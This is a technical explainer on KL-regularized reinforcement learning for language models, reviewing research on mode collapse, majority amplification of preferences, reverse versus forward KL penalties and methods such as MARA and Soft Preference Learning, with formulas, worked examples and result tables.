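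Even on the listed answers, the runs fit the formula only loosely. Where training opposed the model's initial preference, strong penalties often left that preference in place, which may be consistent with the formula. For one value scale, the median reward gap was 0.08, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by only 2.2. At β = 0.005 and 0.002, the model reached the trained side of that scale, but Dierking and colleagues don't list it as doing so at 0.001, where the formula predicts the strongest shift. Each setting had only one run, so this may be chance.

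They then took the models that supervised fine-tuning had made unsteerable and trained them briefly to recognize which answer expressed which view. On multiple-choice questions, this raised steerability from 0.9% to 95%, while the share of favoured answers when nobody asked for a particular view fell only from 100% to 90%. An objective computed only on these neutral questions would give the models similar scores before and after the extra training, although only the retrained models could usually take the opposing view on request.

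## Does the optimum itself lose diversity?

After fine-tuning, language models often give much the same answer to a prompt every time. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a distinct group of responses with substantial probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the tilted optimum is itself narrow in many common settings, so even a perfect optimizer would lose diversity. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that this holds whichever optimization algorithm is used.

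They count a distribution as multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a weaker standard. It proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference does, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Both results follow from the same formula, and they don't conflict, because a response with probability 10⁻⁴³ meets the weaker standard but will never be sampled in practice.

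### Reward gaps and rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the odds formula. Suppose the reference is equally likely to write either of two responses and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the optimum favours the higher-reward response by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. A learned reward can easily be wrong by 0.1, yet a gap of that size means the optimum almost never produces the lower-reward response.

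If two answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps their odds under the reference model, so the answer that starts out rarer stays rarer. Neither a weaker penalty nor better exploration changes this, because the target distribution itself preserves those odds.

A rarer response with a higher reward can catch up, at exactly one value of β. For a common response a and a better but rarer response b, the two are equally likely when

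β = [r(b) − r(a)] / [log ρ(a) − log ρ(b)]

In the four-answer example, B and D are equally likely at β = 0.56. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example of two responses with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the reference favours the first by 1.90 nats. These are equally likely at β = 0.13, and by β = 0.01 the higher-reward response is about ten billion times as likely as the other. A large β keeps both responses, but it also leaves more probability on poor ones.

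These predictions were tested by training a policy with only 100 possible outputs and a separate adjustable probability for each, so it could represent any target. With a weak penalty, the policy collapsed onto the highest-reward output. When two groups of outputs had equal rewards, it never came to favour the rarer group.

Reversing the direction of the KL penalty has limited benefit for diversity. The forward penalty, KL(ρ || π), grows without limit as the policy's probability for any answer the reference can produce approaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is βρ(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equally rewarded answers still keep their reference odds. In the four-answer example at β = 0.1, D gets about 93% of the probability under the forward penalty, instead of over 99.9%, and more than a third of the remainder goes to A,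 the worst answer.

### Making good answers equally likely

If the target is the problem, one can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). They choose a reward threshold, call every response at or above it good, and pick as the anchor z the good response that the reference is most likely to write. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards. Each good response y gets a new one:

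r̄(y) = r(z) + β · [log ρ(z) − log ρ(y)]

Good responses that are rarer under the reference get a larger bonus. At the optimum, a good response y has weight ρ(y)·exp(r̄(y)/β), which simplifies to ρ(z)·exp(r(z)/β). This weight is the same for every good response, so they are all equally likely.

In the four-answer example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C's reward rises to 1.07 and D's falls from 2 to 1.18. These three answers then each have a probability of almost exactly one third. The average original reward drops from 2.00 to 1.33 because MARA does not account for differences in quality above the threshold. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual responses rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand acceptable phrasings would get a thousand times the probability of an idea with one.

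In the first language-model experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs across several values of β collapsed onto a single number, in most cases 1, which was already more likely under the reference. With MARA, many runs learned the format and gave 1 and 2 nearly equally often.

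This shows that MARA can preserve diversity, but the collapse it prevented isn't what the formula predicts for two equally rewarded numbers. Some runs ended on 1 and others on 2, and they can't all have been at the optimum, where the odds of 1 to 2 are the same at every β. The objective also does little to prevent this drift. If 1 were four times as likely as 2 under the reference, a policy that always answered 1 would be 0.22 nats from the optimum. By the shortfall identity, its objective at β = 0.01 would be about 0.002 units of reward below the maximum.

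The second experiment used open-ended prompts and a learned reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with MARA and with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which compare each response's reward with those of others sampled for the same prompt. They scored the responses with the reward model used in training and with a second one. They also estimated how many of ten responses to a prompt were meaningfully different.

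| | Training reward | Second reward model | Semantic diversity | Distinct responses out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The counts of distinct responses have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version of MARA differs clearly from the rest. Ordinary training barely reduced the count, but it did lower semantic diversity (the average distance between numerical representations of the responses), and MARA did not restore it.

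They also applied MARA to models that propose drug molecules. With 10,000 reward evaluations, it found about 4% more molecules above a reward of 0.80 and 11% to 12% more above 0.85, though some of these gains were within the variation between runs. Measures of structural diversity showed no clear improvement.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Rewards learned from human choices give a more concrete version of the argument. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a fraction p of people prefer response a to response b, the reward difference is the log-odds of that preference, log[p/(1 − p)]. Dividing by β and exponentiating, as the odds formula requires, multiplies the reference odds by

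[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

A 60% majority has odds of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises these odds to the tenth power, which is about 58. If both responses are equally likely under the reference, the majority's choice therefore has a 98% share under the optimum. The table gives the share for other majorities under the same assumption.

| Share of people who prefer a | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
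| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, if 51% of people prefer one view and 49% prefer another, the model almost never expresses the minority view. The calculation assumes that the developer doesn't rescale the reward before fine-tuning.

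Whether this amplification is harmful depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues used a preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement may be random error. If one answer is correct and 40% of raters missed it, a model that gives it 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. If the question is a matter of taste, the same concentration nearly excludes the answer that 40% of raters prefer. The reward gap is the same in both cases, so the optimum is too.

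### When the reference is lopsided

An uneven reference, like a weak penalty, can make the optimum neglect a minority. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) study the case β = 1. If 60% of people prefer response a to response b and the reference is equally likely to write either, the optimum chooses a 60% of the time. If the reference favors one, the optimum's odds are the people's odds multiplied by the reference's. For example, if the reference writes b 99 times as often as a, the optimum chooses a over b only 1.5% of the time, even though 60% of people prefer a. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse", and it occurs even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

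In the same example, lowering β at first brings a's share in the optimum closer to the true 60%, but the share then overshoots. It rises to 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are by sampling pairs of responses and comparing their probabilities. For Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two older open models, one response very often had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. If so, the comparison overstates the problem. The exact wording of a long answer is improbable, but the view it expresses may still be common because the model can phrase it in many ways.

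Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus on text that is likely enough under the reference model, and keeps the penalty elsewhere. With this change, the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reward model's pairwise preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79 in the Llama comparison, so a model can match people's preferences between pairs of responses better while its output becomes less varied.

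### Entropy and attachment to the reference

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term, which the penalty counteracts. For majority amplification, the formula supports the second account, because the optimum with no penalty would always give the majority's choice, and raising β restores probability to the minority's choice.

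Slocum and colleagues are right, though, that the penalty combines two separate terms. KL(π || ρ) equals the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log ρ(y) over the policy's responses, minus the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy term keeps the policy close to what the reference would write, while the entropy term spreads it out. Because β multiplies both, a developer can't increase the weight on variety without also increasing the weight on imitating the reference.

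Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight. Calling that weight w and keeping β for the cross-entropy, the optimum is proportional to

ρ(y)^(β/w) · exp(r(y)/w)

Setting w = β recovers the tilted optimum. With w = 1, the objective does not amplify Bradley–Terry preferences. In the four-answer example with β = 0.1 and w = 1, answers A to D have probabilities of 8%, 22%, 20% and 49%, whereas the ordinary optimum gives D nearly all the probability. The odds of B to C also fall from 2:1 to about 1.07:1, which no value of β could achieve under the ordinary objective.

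The new optimum is the old one raised to the power β/w and renormalized, so w/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. It never changes which of two responses is more likely, whereas a temperature applied token by token can. Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, using a variant of DPO that trains directly on preference pairs. In all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures, their method offered a better trade-off than raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model.

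They also gave models up to 128 attempts at math problems. On hard grade-school problems, their method beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher sampling temperature by 4%. On easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works, ordinary DPO did best.

These models don't appear to have reached the optimum of their objective. Slocum and colleagues raised w/β as high as 11 and found that quality fell but most text remained intelligible. According to the formula, the exact optimum at w/β = 10 would be mostly gibberish unless the reward fell by nearly nine units for every nonsensical token. A nonsensical next token with reference probability e⁻¹⁷ gets a weight of 0.18, compared with at most 1 for the most sensible token. A vocabulary may contain 30,000 of these nonsensical tokens, with a combined weight above 5,000. The training data contain few comparisons with gibberish,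 so training does little to push the model towards it.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far, equally good answers have at least kept their reference odds. They lose even that if raters prefer text that sounds familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and attributes part of mode collapse to the preference data rather than the algorithm. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality u(y) plus α times the response's log-probability under the reference:

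r(y) = u(y) + α · log ρ(y)

Substituting this into the tilted optimum gives a distribution proportional to

ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1, which makes the odds between equally good responses more uneven. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and odds of 2:1 become 4:1. If α is 0.5 and β is still 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the same odds become 64:1. Among equally good responses, an exponent of 6 has the same effect as lowering the temperature on whole responses from 1 to 1/6.

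Estimating α requires pairs of responses of equal quality. For such pairs, the Bradley–Terry log-odds that a rater picks the first response should be α times the difference in the two log-probabilities, so α is the slope of a logistic regression. In their work on a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared responses matched on correctness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that raters in this comparison still tended to favour the response that was more likely under base models. But correctness is only part of quality, so if fluent or clear text is also more probable, some of the measured preference may be for quality rather than probability. Length also complicates the estimate, because a longer response almost always has a lower log-probability.

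Verbalized Sampling is meant to avoid the bias without retraining. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities and samples from the list. If this recovers variety, the model retains the less typical answers, which is compatible with the typicality account but doesn't test the exponent 1 + α/β. The gain may also come simply from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, on questions with many valid ones. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 93% of the valid ones and Verbalized Sampling 78%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

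### Is the optimum why a given model is narrow?

A narrow optimum would explain a narrow model only if the model were close to that optimum. Skobelev and colleagues provide a way to separate the possibilities. They measure concentration by the collision probability C, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide. A model's excess concentration over a target population, such as human respondents, then splits in two:

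C(model) − C(population) = [C(optimum) − C(population)] + [C(model) − C(optimum)]

The objective induces the first bracket, and the second comes from estimation and optimization, through limited data, noisy updates or training that stops early. Either bracket can be negative. In the four-answer example, C is 0.37 for the reference, 0.28 for the optimum at β = 1 and 0.999 at β = 0.1. If the reference stands in for the population, the objective adds diversity at β = 1 and removes nearly all of it at β = 0.1.

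Skobelev and colleagues do not measure this split for any model trained with a KL-regularized reward. Their experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which would ideally reproduce the population's distribution, so the first bracket is zero. On three social surveys, three of four recent small Gemma and Qwen models had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of human respondents before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four came close to the human level. In a coding experiment, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning also brought them closer to the human level.

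Random variation between training runs can make models look collapsed. Suppose the optimum answers 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. If 80% of runs end up answering only 1 and 20% only 2, the average over runs matches the optimum. But each run has a collision probability of 1, compared with 0.68 for the optimum, and the excess of 0.32 comes entirely from variation between runs. GX-Chen and colleagues' integer experiment looks more like this than like a narrow optimum, though they don't report the reference's starting odds, which would settle how much of the collapse the objective explains.

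For other models, KL distances could in principle limit the second bracket. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of two distributions differ by at most the square root of their KL divergence. A model 0.01 nats from its optimum would therefore have a collision probability within 0.1 of the optimum's. But Zhao and colleagues found PPO about one nat from the target on their easier tasks, where the bound is close to 1 and rules out almost no difference in collision probability.

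The timing of diversity loss also suggests more than one cause. Karouzos and colleagues (2026), cited by Skobelev and colleagues, found that some model families lose most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to tilt towards, so the tilt can't explain the losses at that stage. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes that models trained with GRPO lose diversity because minimizing reverse KL reinforces the first good solution found. That would make the trained model narrower than its optimum.

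## Does reverse KL make models drop answers the optimum keeps?

The explanation in *Beyond Mode Collapse* involves two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty, KL(π || ρ), helps define the optimum q, while KL(π || q) measures how far the policy is from q. By the shortfall identity, raising the objective lowers KL(π || q), so training minimizes this reverse KL whichever algorithm is used.

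Reversing the KL penalty changes the target, while reversing the distance to q only changes how training ranks policies that don't match it. Arguments for a different divergence are usually about the distance to q, but many of the experiments change the penalty instead.

GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the optimum keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded answers under both reverse and forward KL. With right-or-wrong rewards, the choice between the two therefore changes only how often the optimum is right. If the reference is right 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the formulas in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) give an optimum that is right over 99.9% of the time under reverse KL and 93% under forward KL.

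If the model can represent q exactly, KL(π || q) and KL(q || π) are both lowest at q. Reverse KL's tendency to settle on one mode of a target, called "mode-seeking", therefore can't explain a dropped answer when the model can represent the target and training has finished. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) includes the capacity condition when it predicts that reverse KL will capture the major mode "under realistic model capacity".

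### Two digits chosen independently

Suppose the target gives probability 1/2 to the string 00 and 1/2 to 11, and the model has to choose the two digits independently. The model can't match the target, because the target's second digit depends on the first.

Suppose the target produces 00 and 11 with probability 1/2 each, and the policy chooses each digit independently. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy ever produces 01 or 10, because the target never does. Only the policy that always produces 00 and the policy that always produces 11 avoid both strings, and each has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Forward KL is infinite if the policy never produces 00 or never produces 11. It is lowest when each digit is a fair coin flip, so that all four strings have probability 1/4 and half the output is invalid. The forward KL is then ln(0.5/0.25), which is also ln 2.

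So reverse KL drops a valid answer, while forward KL produces invalid ones. Which error is worse depends on the use. A user who wants one correct answer is better off with the reverse KL policy.

A real tilted optimum gives invalid strings a small but nonzero probability, so β also matters. Let the reference be uniform over the four strings, with a reward of 1 for 00 and 11 and 0 for the others. The table compares the optimum with the best policy that chooses its digits independently.

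| β | Optimum: 00 / 11 / invalid | Best independent policy: 00 / 11 / invalid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% / 37% / 27% | 25% / 25% / 50% |
| 0.4 | 46% / 46% / 8% | 73% / 2% / 25% |
| 0.1 | 50% / 50% / under 0.01% | over 99.9% / under 0.01% / under 0.01% |

(Swapping 00 and 11 in the last two rows gives an equally good policy.) When β is above 0.5, the best independent policy spreads its probability evenly, even though it minimizes reverse KL. Below 0.5, it favours one string, and more strongly as β falls. Reverse KL therefore reduces diversity here only when the policy can't match the target and the penalty is weak.

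### Can a language model reach its target?

A language model can easily represent the two-digit target by picking the first digit at random and then copying it. Other targets are harder because, to match q one token at a time, the model must multiply the reference's probability for each token by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's possible completions after that token, and then rescale. With a right-or-wrong reward and a weak penalty, that average is essentially proportional to the chance that the reference will finish correctly. For a proof, the model's probability for each possible first word would therefore have to reflect how often the reference reaches a valid proof from that word.

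*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues that combining some token-by-token models with quite simple checks produces targets that no token-by-token model can match. The result doesn't establish how common these targets are in practice, or how close a policy can get to them.

### Small β with an unreachable target

Dymetman uses this possibility to explain why models trained on right-or-wrong rewards lose diversity. He starts from the filtered reference, which is the reference with all wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, and proves that the tilted optimum approaches it as β goes to zero. If the reference is right 35% of the time, the forward KL from the filtered reference to the optimum is already below 0.0001 nats at β = 0.1. He also proves that reverse KL from a policy to the filtered reference is infinite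 if the policy gives any wrong answer a positive probability, which language models always do. So reverse-KL training can't use the filtered reference itself as a target.

The next step is an exact comparison of two policies. Write μ for the probability that a policy answers correctly. Then

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β · [KL(π′ || ρ) − KL(π || ρ)]

As β shrinks, the second term matters less, and the more accurate policy eventually scores higher, however narrow it is. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and almost matches the filtered reference. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. With his probabilities, the narrow policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

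Dymetman's last step is to argue that the most accurate policies a language model can reach are narrow ones. Memorizing one correct answer only requires giving one token a high probability at each position, while reproducing the whole range of correct answers requires getting every branching point right. This is plausible, but he calls the conclusion a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. It fails wherever the model can also reach a broad policy of nearly the same accuracy. If the memorized answer is 0.1 percentage points more accurate but 5 nats further from the reference, it scores higher on the KL-regularized objective only when β is below 0.0002.

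He illustrates the mechanism with the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one. The reference is correct about 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered reference gives almost half its probability to the six other correct sequences.

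The same restricted model can get much closer to the filtered reference, as Dymetman emphasizes, but the policy that minimizes forward KL to that reference is correct only about 39% of the time. As with the two digits, most of the preserved variety comes with wrong answers.

He then lifted the restriction. Gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed when β was small, but starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. The model could now represent the target, so the path that training took must have caused the collapse.

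### Answers that reinforce themselves

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu offer an account of how that path goes wrong. They study a single choice among several outcomes, where the policy holds a score for each outcome and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let A(i) be the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If training follows the exact gradient of average reward, then

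d/dt log[π(i)/π(j)] = π(i)·A(i) − π(j)·A(j)

When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one gains probability relative to the other, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more.

The effect can be large. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.7. Training under these dynamics with no penalty until 99% of answers are correct raises the odds between the correct answers from 2:1 to about 14:1. After that, the odds grow roughly with the square root of training time, because the advantages shrink as the wrong answer disappears. This is slower than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues suggest.

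They claim that their equation holds whatever the KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding a KL penalty changes the objective. The reward of outcome i becomes r(i) − β·log[π(i)/ρ(i)], and its score z(i) then changes at the rate

dz(i)/dt = −β · π(i) · { log[π(i)/q(i)] − KL(π || q) }

This is β times the reverse-KL gradient derived in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), with the sign reversed because training moves down the gradient. The term in braces is zero for every outcome when π equals q. As long as all outcomes keep a positive probability, the probabilities stop changing only there. Collapse is therefore not inevitable with the penalty, and exact training would eventually bring the odds back to 2:1.

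The factor π(i) remains, however, so an answer that has become rare gets tiny updates even when it is far below its target probability. In the example, when 99% of answers are correct, a penalty with β = 0.1 would pull the odds back about three times as hard as the reward pushes them apart. With β = 0.001, the reward would push about 30 times as hard as the penalty pulls. A run with a small β can therefore drift far from the optimum's odds and stop before the penalty corrects them.

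This feedback also depends on the update rule. If each step instead multiplied every answer's probability by the exponential of its advantage times a step size, and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, two answers with equal rewards would keep the same odds relative to each other. So the claim that collapse is inherent in expected return, independent of the algorithm, is too strong. Expected return doesn't depend on how the model splits probability between equally good answers, and the preference for the more common one comes from ordinary gradient steps on softmax scores.

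One of their experiments helps separate the explanations. On a small grid, two end points had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached the first almost every time. A policy that used all 42 paths equally would go there 83% of the time, so the number of paths alone doesn't explain the result. An unreachable target doesn't explain it either, because a modified version of GRPO kept both end points at similar frequencies. Self-reinforcement predicts the overshoot, although random variation in the samples could contribute. The experiment used an entropy bonus instead of a penalty towards a language model, so it only tests the mechanism.

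### Changing the direction of the penalty

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiments with other divergences in *The Choice of Divergence*. Training often improves a model's first attempt but lowers pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, and they blame reverse KL for this. They instead use forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from two distributions to their midpoint.

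They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird benchmark to write SQL database queries, then tested it on Bird, Spider (a different SQL benchmark), and mathematics.

| Percent solved | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, several attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
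| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL are nearly tied. They differ widely on the other tasks, which measure what the model forgets. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics instead, the average pass@k was 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon, compared with 65.4% before training.

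These runs differed in more than the divergence. With the new penalties, Li and colleagues first picked out the problems that the untrained model already solved in at least 6 of 8 attempts (7 of 8 for Qwen). They applied only the penalty to those problems, computing it on stored answers from the untrained model, and only the reward to the rest. They gave reverse KL a weight of 0.01, because larger weights held back learning, and Jensen–Shannon a weight of 0.2. When they applied both terms to all the data, pass@16 on Bird rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, but first-attempt accuracy fell from 62.8% to 57.4%. So on Bird, which problems the penalty is applied to matters at least as much as the penalty's direction.

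*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* seems to argue the opposite about forgetting. It points out that the usual intuition about reverse KL assumes a policy with only one mode. If the policy has an old mode and a new one, reverse KL can move the new mode towards the target and leave the old one in place, while forward KL pulls probability away from the old one. But the book compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a new task, whereas Li and colleagues apply forward KL to the model's own old answers. Forward KL preserves what the training samples contain, so it protects old abilities only when the samples include them.

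*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments that fit this. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on mathematics and then on general chat. Reverse KL prevented 26% of the loss in mathematical performance that chat training caused without a penalty, and forward KL prevented 73%. The paper's proposed method, CoKL, penalizes only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, and it prevented 75%.

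The same paper has a smaller test that bears more directly on dropped answers. A small network chose from a finite set of actions, several of them correct, and training used the exact average reward and the exact penalty, with no sampling. Among runs that were all about 96% correct, CoKL kept more of the correct actions, and stayed closer to their original proportions, than forward or reverse KL did. Yet the optimum under either forward or reverse KL keeps the correct actions in exactly their original proportions. So a model can lose correct answers that its optimum keeps, even without sampling noise. The network's shared parameters or unfinished training could be responsible.

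Forward KL doesn't always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and says this was probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

An advantage for forward KL also wouldn't explain why reverse KL loses answers. The gradient of KL(q || π) with respect to an answer's score is π(i) − q(i). Because this whole expression isn't multiplied by π(i), training strongly raises the score of an answer the model has almost stopped giving if its target probability is substantial. Forward KL thus reduces self-reinforcement, but it also covers more modes when the model can't reach the target, so both explanations predict the same gain. The same ambiguity affects Zhao and colleagues' infilling test, where the target was fixed and forward-KL training got closer to it as measured by KL in both directions.

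### Changing the target

Other methods train the policy toward a different distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* presents distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which samples a group of responses and gives each a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. DMPO computes the policy's share for each response from the average log-probability per token, so that long responses aren't at a disadvantage. It then adds the squared difference between the two shares to the GRPO loss.

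The paper presents this as an approximation to forward KL, but it covers only responses that the current policy samples. It doesn't directly raise the probability of a solution that has disappeared from the samples. The target also omits the reference model, so two equally rewarded responses get equal shares even if one was far more likely at the start. On NP-Bench, a set of hard optimization problems such as finding short routes, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality and GRPO scored 40.1%. On a version with images, they scored 43.1% and 38.4%. These gains may come from better exploration, and the scores don't measure how many good solutions the policy kept.

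Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group, which cancels the factor π(i). Without a penalty, the resulting policy should produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid hypotheses, and counted how many a fine-tuned language model produced. Both methods used a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

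| Valid hypotheses recovered | GRPO | Rewards divided by frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than those from changing the divergence. But dividing by frequency moves the target towards equal probabilities for equally good hypotheses, whereas the tilted optimum keeps the reference's odds between them. If the reference strongly favours some hypotheses, the method would find more hypotheses than GRPO even if GRPO had reached its optimum.

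Exact frequencies are useless when no two outcomes are identical, as with images. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, instead divide each reward by a measure of how many similar outcomes are in the group. They first tested this on a navigation task with four equally high reward peaks. GRPO put all its probability on the same peak in all five seeds, so the choice wasn't random. With density scaling, each peak got between 24% and 26%. The same kind of network can therefore represent all four peaks, so limited capacity doesn't explain GRPO's collapse. Density scaling lowered average reward from 6.96 to 4.59, because GRPO stayed close to the top of its peak while the scaled version also covered the slopes.

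Shekhawat and colleagues then trained two small language models to rewrite prompts for an image generator. When the reward covered both attractiveness and fidelity to the original prompt, density scaling raised the effective number of distinct images per prompt from 8.8 to 13.0 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 9.6 to 12.7 for GPT-2, with little change in fidelity. When the reward covered fidelity alone, Qwen3-0.6B's number rose from 9.5 to 20.1, but its fidelity score fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Density scaling again changes the target, so the added variety doesn't show that GRPO failed to reach its own target.

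A better test would keep q, the loss and the data fixed and vary only the starting point. If the target is unreachable, a policy that starts close to q should drift away from it and become narrower. If self-reinforcement early in training causes the narrowing, the policy should stay close to q. Dymetman's warm start comes closest to this test and supports the self-reinforcement explanation, but only for a model of 27 sequences.

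## What happens to diversity when answers are simply right or wrong?

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. The formula therefore predicts that training makes the model answer correctly more often without changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

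### The optimum's success rate

Let p be the reference's probability of answering a prompt correctly and μ the policy's. Write ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ for the reference's distributions over correct answers alone and incorrect answers alone, and π⁺ and π⁻ for the policy's. A correct answer has probability μ·π⁺(y) under the policy and p·ρ⁺(y) under the reference, so its log-ratio is log(μ/p) + log[π⁺(y)/ρ⁺(y)]. Treating incorrect answers the same way and averaging splits the KL divergence into three terms:

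KL(π || ρ) = D(μ, p) + μ · KL(π⁺ || ρ⁺) + (1 − μ) · KL(π⁻ || ρ⁻)

D(μ, p) = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log[(1 − μ)/(1 − p)]

The average reward is just μ, so the last two terms add to the penalty without earning anything. The best policy makes both zero by keeping the reference's proportions among correct answers and among incorrect ones. It then only has to choose the μ that maximizes μ − β·D(μ, p), which gives

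log[μ/(1 − μ)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + 1/β

μ = p·exp(1/β) / [1 − p + p·exp(1/β)]

The log-odds of a correct answer therefore rise by 1/β on every training prompt. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers correctly more than half the time on any prompt that the reference solves more than about once in 22,000 attempts.

| Reference's success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Largest possible KL (nats) |
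| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 96% | 6.9 |

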